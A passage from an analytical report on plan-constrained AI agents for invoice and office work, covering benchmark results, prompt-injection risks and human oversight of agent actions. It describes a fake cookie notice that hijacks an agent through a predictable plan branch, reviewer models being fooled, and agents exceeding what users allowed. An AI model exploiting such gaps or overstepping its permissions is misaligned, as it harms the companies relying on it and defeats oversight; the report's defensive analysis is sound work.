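The choice of planner mattered much more. Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, all with UI-TARS reading the screen. Within five attempts, GPT-5's plans solved 12 tasks and Grok-4's solved 10, while those of the other seven models solved between four and six. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no good strategy for navigating a complicated program.

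GPT-5 led because of its later attempts. On the first attempt it solved three tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved five. Gemini's plans for a task were much alike, so when one failed, the others usually failed too. The ranking might be different for a company that can run only one plan, but 17 tasks are too few to be sure.

The planner's instructions mattered just as much. Without CaMeL-NOVA's guidance on checking the screen and handling common problems, plans solved 4 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt instead of 25. The team developed the guidance by studying successful plans on OSWorld, so the gain may be smaller on programs they never looked at. A company would probably have to do similar work for its own accounting software.

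All nine planners date from 2025, and reactive agents have improved a great deal since. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for a revised version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent system at 90.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7% in Foerster and colleagues' test, counting default successes, and 58.1% in published results that allowed 50 steps.

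Current models should also write much better plans, so 15% is a poor guide to what a fixed plan could achieve today. But fixed plans may not improve as fast as reactive agents. Some of the reactive agents' progress may come from noticing mistakes on the screen and recovering from them, which a planner that never sees the screen can't do.

### The price of foresight

CaMeL-NOVA's plans had about ten times as many branches as plans that call named functions, and most of those branches had little to do with the work itself:

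| What decides the branch | Screen plans | Plans with named functions |
|---|---|---|
| What a model found on the screen or in the data | 40% | 14% |
| Whether the last action worked | 27% | 0% |
| Whether the situation matched a prediction | 23% | 6% |
| The plan's own logic, such as a loop counter | 9% | 79% |

A branch for handling a click that did nothing is weak evidence that invoices are irregular, and a "record invoice" function would make most such branches unnecessary. The number of branches also depended on the program, averaging 52 in plans for Chrome and 23 in plans for a word processor.

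Planning once takes fairly few tokens. The earlier figures, about twice the reactive agent's tokens for CaMeL-NOVA and 30 times for Fides, are too high for a single plan because the two protected agents had up to five attempts per task, while the reactive agent apparently had only one.

For a set of 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA cost $5.40 (about 32 cents each) and Fides cost $76.07 (about $4.47 each). These figures leave out the cost of the small model, which the team ran on its own machines.

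Branches for common nuisances carry a less obvious risk, because attackers can predict them too. Nearly every plan for a browser task includes a routine for dismissing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. Although the attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, they could choose the page where the next steps took place.

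The team tried two ways of using additional models to catch the fake notices. One caught 6 of 10 attacks and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The other caught 5 of 10 attacks of a more advanced kind and raised false alarms on 3 of 17 harmless tasks. A planner that adds a general routine for closing pop-ups will therefore finish more tasks but give outsiders another way to mislead the agent.

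### Programs for website tasks

Piet and colleagues judged WebArena's tasks instead of running them, which avoided problems with clicking. Their six annotators found no task that needed a new plan partway through, and also recorded which programs would need a model to interpret text during the run.

| Simulated website | Tasks | Fixed program is enough | Program also needs a quarantined model |
|---|---|---|---|
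| Shop | 192 | 154 | 38 |
| Encyclopedia | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| Forum | 129 | 106 | 23 |
| Map | 128 | 101 | 27 |
| Software projects | 204 | 185 | 19 |
| Shop management | 184 | 151 | 33 |
| Total | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) |

One task in the last column is to delete negative reviews. The program can fetch each review, use the model to classify it as negative or not, and delete it if it is negative. A customer might word a complaint so that the model misclassifies it and the program keeps it, but the wording can't make the program do anything else.

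The annotators asked whether a suitable program could exist, which is a weaker requirement than that a planner would write it. A task counts as fitting a plan even if the program needs a fallback that the planner might not think of, as with the misspelt search for "furniture".

One annotator labelled each website's tasks, and then all six discussed the labels until they agreed. This method can catch careless errors, but it doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. The team was also arguing for this kind of agent. Still, the result was so one-sided that a few doubtful labels would hardly change it.

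The assumption about functions matters far more. The forum software has only 16 functions for outside programs, and they support about 43 of its 129 tasks (33%). The software-project site has hundreds of functions, but some of its tasks can still be done only through the screen. Functions that use scripted clicks can fill these gaps, but they may break as software robots do.

Someone would therefore have to build and maintain a lot of software before an agent could approach the 100% figure. Needing that software doesn't make the work unpredictable, and the annotation is good evidence that the steps in WebArena's tasks can be predicted.

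### When the screen misbehaves

Both benchmarks normally give agents a screen free of interruptions. Two newer tests add everyday interruptions, but both have been used only with reactive agents.

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of disturbance to the OSWorld tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the small model from the CaMeL-NOVA test, solved 24.2% of tasks on a clean screen and an average of 18.1% with a disturbance. (The published average of 18.7% includes the clean runs.) Pop-ups reduced its success rate to 10.3%, a login check to 10.5% and a change of screen resolution to 11.7%. Other disturbances, such as stray marks on the screen, made little difference.

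The model often clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was in full view. When the network was down, it kept trying the same actions. So letting the model choose each step didn't ensure that it would respond sensibly to a surprise, at least with a model this small.

Sun and colleagues then gave the model extra training and added a second model that checked the computer before the task began and described each change on the screen. Success rose to 21.5% with pop-ups and 20.2% with login checks. A fixed plan can also easily include a check for a network connection or a login page before the task starts. If the agent has no password, the plan can have it hand the task to a person immediately.

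Stronger models have trouble with interruptions too. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 207 website and phone tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance. Six agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

Every agent's success rate fell, by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original level. The best agent's rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. In a pilot study, people completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the same ten-step limit, so the disturbances hadn't made those tasks impossible.

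Delays and interruptions reduced success the most, by 35% on average. Changes to the screen's appearance reduced it by only 16%. This is encouraging for a plan that names a button and lets a model find it, because a new colour or position doesn't require a new branch in the plan. An interruption between two steps is harder to handle, since the next planned action may no longer make sense.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much the agents' actions changed by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the undisturbed sequence into the disturbed one. Even when both runs succeeded, the number of changes averaged 81% of the length of the undisturbed sequence.

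A recording of the clicks from one successful run would therefore be little use in the next. But the work may still have been plannable, because some of the difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, and a plan with a few branches and loops can allow many sequences of clicks. Foerster and colleagues found similar variety in the plans themselves. Three plans for the same screen task shared less than 5% of their possible paths, although several of them might work.

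### Whether benchmark tasks resemble work

Piet and colleagues give "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them" as an example of a request that needs replanning. The emails determine the steps, so nobody can write the program before opening them. WebArena contains no such request, so the annotators counted none.

Benchmark designers have good reasons to leave these requests out. A script has to check the result, which is easier when the request includes everything the agent must do. If the request were to act on emails, the designer would also have to decide which emails the agent should obey. One sender might ask for a meeting, another for a refund and a third for a copy of the customer list.

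Requests of this kind are common in offices, where much of the work arrives as messages from other people. About a tenth of the orders that Strong and Miller studied raised a question for the salesperson. A benchmark with nobody to ask can't include such cases, so we can infer little from the zero about the share of office requests that would need replanning.

Researchers could estimate that share by sampling the requests employees actually send to an agent. After each task, annotators would check whether any necessary step came from a document or reply that the planner could not have read. They would also have to distinguish trusted colleagues' messages, which a planner can usually read safely, from outsiders' messages.

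Benchmarks can also make plans look worse than they would be in a workplace. Some OSWorld requests are as vague as "Increase font here", and the planner receives no description of what is on the screen. Much of CaMeL-NOVA's plan consists of branches that check whether a browser is open and which page it shows. An employer could remove many of these branches by starting every task from the same screen or telling the planner what is open.

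Plans made in advance work better on short tasks, because each extra step is another chance for something unforeseen to happen. The reactive agents in the CaMeL-NOVA comparison had at most 15 steps, so they could only solve short tasks. A newer benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on it in simulations of about 40 minutes per task.

That score gives credit for partly completed tasks, which can hide how often an agent finishes. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% for whole tasks, on a modified version of the benchmark. An agent held to a plan could also do most of a long task and still fail, since one missing branch near the end could leave the invoice unpaid.

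Scoring only the end result can also hide trouble along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, against 83.4% on OSWorld. That such lists can be written fits the earlier finding that skilled people largely agree on the main steps of a task. But the annotators knew what the tasks involved when they wrote the subgoals, whereas a planner has to name them beforehand.

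### How often a plan can be used again

The proposed store of tested workflows depends on many requests sharing the same plan. Two studies measured the reuse of agents' plans, although their goal was to save time and money, not to improve security.

Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, studied requests to personal assistants, such as to give flight times or play a poem. They say about 30% of requests are identical or similar. Their system removes details such as dates and cities before comparing requests, so a request for a ticket from Hefei to Beijing and one for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai can share a plan.

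Reuse looks far more common without the details of each request. Li and colleagues report how accurately their system recognised requests that could use an earlier plan, and those rates imply that about 2,590 of 2,644 requests (98%) could. The lower figure seems to come from comparing the original wording of requests. As with invoices, how repetitive the work looks depends on which differences one ignores.

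The study also has a headline figure of 93% for "effective" reuse, which measures how often a reused plan led to the same response as a new one. The team ran 20 requests five times each with a reused plan, and the responses matched in 93 of the 100 tests. This is some evidence that reused plans work, but 20 short commands are a small sample, and most office requests are more complicated than opening an app.

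In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) tested plan reuse on harder questions. After each success, their system removed names and numbers from the plan and stored it under a keyword such as "mean calculation". In a test on 100 questions about companies' finances, 46% matched a stored plan, and 48% did in another run.

These averages include the early questions, when the store was nearly empty. In the 48% run, only 14% of the first fifth of the questions matched a stored plan, but the running totals imply that about 15 of the last 19 did. A company that kept such a store for months might reach a high rate of reuse on one kind of work. But Zhang and colleagues found that specific tasks rarely recurred in GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions for general assistants.

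Looser matching allows plans to be reused more often but sometimes selects the wrong one. When the system also accepted roughly similar keywords, the share of finance questions with a match rose from 46% to 64%, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77.0%. For a system that makes payments, writing a new plan would usually be better than using one that almost fits.

The reuse rates also don't measure how often a stored plan could run unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a small model adapts the plan to each question, and the planner reads the results after every round to decide what to do next. A plan-constrained agent could safely adapt a stored plan to the user's request, but it would have to finish before the planner read anything from the supplier's invoice.

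## What exceptions mean for human oversight

When an agent meets a case its plan doesn't cover, it can sometimes replan safely. Otherwise, a person has to handle the case. Whether that person can protect the company depends largely on how many cases arrive and how rare the dangerous ones are.

### The workload

Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day. If 10% of the tasks run into something the plan doesn't cover, and a clerk spends two minutes on each, review takes about 33 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than four people. At 1%, review takes a little over three hours a day, and at 30% it takes 100.

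In two minutes, a clerk can notice a wrong amount but can't phone the supplier about it. Better plans will probably remove the quick exceptions first, so the workload will fall more slowly than the number of exceptions. For example, the two-minute average might come from 900 exceptions a day that take one minute each and 100 that take 11 minutes. If new branches handle all of the quick ones, the number of exceptions falls by 90%, but the clerks still have about 18 hours of work a day.

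### A departure from the plan as an alarm

An exception can also be a warning. When an agent asks permission to do something outside its plan, the reason may be an honest surprise or an attack. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful and always leads to such a request. If h is the share of tasks that are harmful and r is the share of harmless tasks that also depart from the plan, then:

share of departures that are harmful = h / (h + r(1 − h))

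| Harmless tasks that depart | Departures a day | Review time at two minutes each | Harmful departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 3,000 | 100 hours | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10% | About 1,000 | 33 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | About 100 | 3.4 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | About 11 | 22 minutes | 1 in 11 |

Even at 10%, the alarm narrows the search, since a departure is ten times as likely to be harmful as a task picked at random. But a clerk who approves every request will be right about 999 times in 1,000 and still let through the day's only attack. The clerk will rarely see that checking was worthwhile. If the company's policy is to approve departures that look reasonable, its protection against that attack depends on how carefully the clerk checks that one request.

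The assumption that harmful tasks always depart from the plan is also optimistic. Foerster and colleagues tested fake cookie notices that led the agent to a hostile website through a branch already in its plan. Attacks like this raise no alarm, no matter how rare false alarms are.

### Sorting exceptions by the harm they could do

A company can improve these odds by asking people only about departures that could do serious damage. Suppose the harmful departure and 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones involve an action such as making a payment or changing a supplier's record. People then have 51 requests to review, one of which is harmful. Spending ten minutes on each would take eight and a half hours, about a quarter of the time it would take to spend two minutes on every departure.

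The company must still decide how to handle the other 950 cases. It could let the agent continue but make only changes that are easy to undo, or it could leave the cases for a clerk, who wouldn't have to make any security decisions. The company should sort cases by the action requested, which ordinary software can check, rather than by the reason given, which an attacker may have written. Even reading data can be risky if the agent can then send it to an outside website.

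Only a few of an agent's actions may need the closest human attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. But a task can contain many actions. If the irreversible ones were distributed at random, about 15% of 20-action tasks would include at least one. The 0.8% figure also relies on the judgments of a model that often didn't know what systems the customer had built around the agent.

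The "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, sorts actions in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely and edit those in the current project, where programmers can usually reverse a change. A second model checks riskier actions, such as running commands. Its quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and a slower second check cut that to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a small set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

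OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted the user because they went beyond the agent's restricted workspace. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer method for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. In tests, the reviewer refused about 90% of actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. People trying to break it still got it to approve actions it should have refused, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to offer guarantees.

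The security of a plan-constrained agent depends on whether the reviewing model can grant permission or only refuse it. If the model can only refuse, an attacker who fools it gains nothing beyond what the plan already allowed. If it can approve departures from the plan, the company is relying on the model's good but fallible judgment instead of the plan's guarantee.

### What people do with approval requests

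Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of coding agents accept 97% of requests to carry out a single action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

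Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused only about 5%. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. But fatigue can't fully explain the results, because testers approved more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared what happened to a test computer.

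People also added little as a second check. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check worked, and testers who have never seen a project differ from employees guarding their own company's money. A clerk who knows the suppliers should catch more than 13.6% of attacks. But if clerks did no better, the company in the earlier example would stop about one attack a week and approve the other six.

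Experience changes how people supervise agents. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That may work for a programmer watching one agent, but nobody can watch an agent process 10,000 invoices a day, and an interruption may come after a payment has been sent.

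*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

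Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habit more than justified trust. That inference is weak because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. All the agents received updates during the study, and the team had no measure of the code's quality. Reviewers were also still approving fewer than half of the submissions at the end.

### Missing what the alarm misses

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over one's own checks. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's figures, describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people working without an aid missed 3%.

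A plan can have the same effect, because clerks who learn that dangerous cases cause a departure from the plan may assume that a task with no departure is safe. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which studies how people supervise coding agents, distinguishes visible failures, which make the need for human judgment explicit, from silent ones, which people have to look for unprompted. A request to leave the plan is visible, but a payment approved because false information led the agent down the wrong branch is a silent failure.

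The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and do the rest. Because the system usually works, those people get little practice and lose track of what it is doing. They become less prepared for the hardest cases, which they have to take over when the system fails.

A clerk in an accounts office learns what each supplier's invoices normally look like by handling the ordinary ones. A clerk who sees only the exceptions may not notice that an account number is new or that the supplier never used to ask for prepayment. If agents do the ordinary work, it is also unclear how new staff would gain the unwritten knowledge that the experienced order processors in Strong and Miller's study had.

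Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to processing invoices than to flying aircraft. A pilot may have seconds to take over, while a clerk can usually spend an hour finding out what happened. A clerk who handles 100 exceptions a day also gets plenty of practice. But the problem grows as plans improve and exceptions become rarer, because a clerk who sees only one a week will have little idea what to do with it.

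A company could give clerks some ordinary invoices to process by hand and mix simulated attacks into the requests they review. This would keep them in practice and show how many attacks they catch. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* doesn't suggest such tests, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that companies should measure what human oversight detects, how long it takes and how well people recover from errors.

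### Before, during or after the work

People can review an agent's plan before it starts, its risky steps as they come up, or its records after it finishes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) includes the first two among the main forms of oversight it recommends, and says that high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval.

| When a person looks | What they can judge | Main weakness |
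|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Which actions the plan allows | Nobody has seen the invoice yet |
| Before a risky step | The action and the actual data | Frequent requests become a habit |
| After the run | The result and how the agent reached it | The money may have gone |

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of single requests. The commentary on Anthropic's figures concludes that people are good at judging plans, but a high rejection rate doesn't show that they find the dangerous flaws. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another approach.

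In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) found that most people trusted an AI assistant's plans even when the plans were flawed. They had 248 people use the assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, with flawed plans for three tasks and sound plans for the other three. They scored how well each person's trust matched the quality of the plan. The average scores were between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed plans and between 0.75 and 0.97 on the sound ones.

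Some participants could edit the plans, which did more harm than good overall. Editing lowered the average quality score of the sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It helped with the worst plan, which put two actions into one step, so the assistant missed a transaction. Nobody got the right result with the original version of that plan, but 10 to 13% of those who could edit it did. The participants were online workers with invented tasks, so an accountant reading a payment plan might do better.

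In the same experiment, one plan for choosing a trip was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan beforehand could not have revealed this mistake, because the assistant made it while carrying out the plan. When people could step in during the run, the success rate rose from about 5% to 22%, though most still missed the mistake.

Checks during the run also save work. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 30 and nobody looks until the end, it may have to redo 28 steps. With a check after step 10, it has to redo only eight. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing checkpoints that minimise the expected total time, including the time to confirm, find the mistake, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the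 end, and 39 of them preferred the extra checks. The method places checks to save time, but a company worried about fraud would put one just before the payment even if that made the average task slower.

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes avoids interruptions, but people miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket, and only three people noticed. In another task, a participant trusted a log that recorded the agent putting three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

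The team then compared ways of summarising a run. People correctly rejected 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design had different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The same could happen with an agent held to a plan, because a record can show that it followed the approved plan exactly even when it paid the wrong amount.

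In the third study, a new display based on the list helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. People who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. Better displays are worth having, but companies should test whether they improve decisions before relying on them.

Checking a random sample of finished tasks is good for finding common mistakes. If 2% of payments are wrong, a daily sample of 100 should contain about two of them. But if one task in 10,000 is an attack, the same sample has only a 1% chance of including an attack. A company should therefore review every high-value payment before it is made and use samples to see how well the rest of the system works.

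### Judging a plan with 40 branches

People in these experiments never judged a plan as complicated as those for agents that work through a screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. At ten seconds a line, reading one would take about 35 minutes. Reading a separate plan for each of 10,000 daily tasks would take almost 6,000 hours a day.

A reviewer can read every line of a plan without understanding everything it can do. Forty yes-or-no choices in a row can combine in about a trillion ways. Real plans have far fewer paths, since many branches end the run or rejoin the main route, but still too many for a reviewer to follow one at a time. Three plans for the same task can also look very different, so approving one does little to prepare a reviewer for the next.

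Missing branches are even harder to spot. A reviewer can see what the plan does if the purchase order is missing, but if the plan doesn't cover a supplier who sends two invoices with the same number, the reviewer has to think of that case on their own. People who do the work every day are more likely than programmers to think of it, but they may not be able to read the code.

Asking a person to approve limits on what the plan can do is much more realistic than asking them to review 40 branches about windows and buttons. For an invoice, the reviewer might read a few sentences saying that the agent pays at most once, only after a manager's approval, never more than the order amount, and only into the account on file. Software can check some of these limits on every path, as CaMeLoT does with its rules for the order of actions.

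This works best when the plan calls functions such as "pay supplier" instead of clicking buttons. A company can also have experts spend half an hour reading one plan carefully, then reuse it for thousands of invoices over a year.

### When every exception becomes a branch

The obvious way to reduce escalations is to add the solution to the plan each time a clerk resolves an unfamiliar case. The agent can then handle the same kind of case alone. Each addition saves time, but it also lets the agent do something the plan used to prevent.

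Suppose several suppliers ask the company to register on their portals, and clerks confirm that the requests are genuine. If the company then adds a branch that lets the agent register whenever a supplier asks, the clerks will no longer see these requests, including fraudulent ones. A narrower branch could allow registration only at web addresses that the purchasing department has already confirmed. It would cover fewer requests but keep the check that made the clerks' decisions safe.

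The effect may not show up in the company's figures. Suppose new branches cut departures among harmless tasks from 10% to 1%, but half of the harmful tasks now fit a branch too. Clerks see about 100 alarms a day instead of 1,000, but one attack every two days goes through without an alarm. Only about one alarm in 200 is real, compared with one in 100 if every attack still caused a departure. Clerks would see about 100 alarms a day in either case, so the company can't detect the missed attacks by counting escalations.

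This can happen quickly when each user decides alone, as with permission rules for coding agents. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's automatic mode ignores the broadest rules for this reason. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that always let the agent start another copy of itself without restrictions.

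These users probably wanted to stop an annoying interruption, and a broad rule does that better than a narrow one. Clerks with 1,000 exceptions a day would have the same incentive.

The benefit of a new branch also depends on how often it will be used. Many odd cases, like the one-offs in the invented invoice log, will seldom come up again, so a company that adds a branch after each one will collect many permissions it hardly ever needs. Waiting until an exception has come up several times loses little convenience, though a dishonest supplier could still get around this safeguard by repeating the same unusual request until the company automates the answer.

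### Who should decide what the plan permits

The clerk who handled an exception knows the most about it, but shouldn't be able to change the plan alone. Every new branch in the plan saves clerks time, and they may not see how it could be misused. A security team is biased toward rejecting branches, because people will blame it for a fraud but rarely for a late invoice. The best owner for the plan is usually the manager responsible for the whole process, such as the head of accounts payable, who answers for both the losses and the delays. Clerks can propose branches, and security staff should be able to block those that move money, change permissions or send data outside the organization.

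Leaving the decision to a distant committee is unlikely to help. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites research by DORA, a programme that studies software teams, which linked approval by outside boards to slower changes but not to more stable systems. This is only a correlation, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to have such boards. The commentary also cites a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, in which Ben Green warned that oversight can shift the blame for a bad system onto the person who approved its output. If a branch later lets a fraud through, the manager who accepted the branch should be responsible, not the clerk who saw one strange invoice among hundreds.

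A good reply to the worry about growing plans is that a new branch replaces a hurried decision with one that somebody has thought about. The case that Geambasu and colleagues make for tested workflows over improvised ones applies to new branches too. They want expert developers to be able to approve what enters their proposed store, partly because an attacker might cause the store to produce a harmful workflow.

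Whether the branch makes the company safer depends on what would otherwise have happened. A tested branch that checks the web address every time is probably safer than either a tired clerk who approves nearly everything or a reactive agent that reads the letter and decides for itself. It is less safe than stopping or having a clerk phone the supplier. Unlike a clerk's mistake, which affects one invoice, a mistake in the branch affects every later case that reaches it.

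For common exceptions, a narrow, tested branch will often be the better choice. The owner should have someone test it with both fraudulent and honest cases. After each addition, the owner should also reread the limits on the whole plan, because two branches that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, one branch might let the agent update a supplier's email address, and another might accept a new bank account if someone confirms it from the address on file. A fraudster who got the agent to change the email address could then confirm their own bank account. Giving each branch an expiry date would also force the owner to decide whether the company still needs it.
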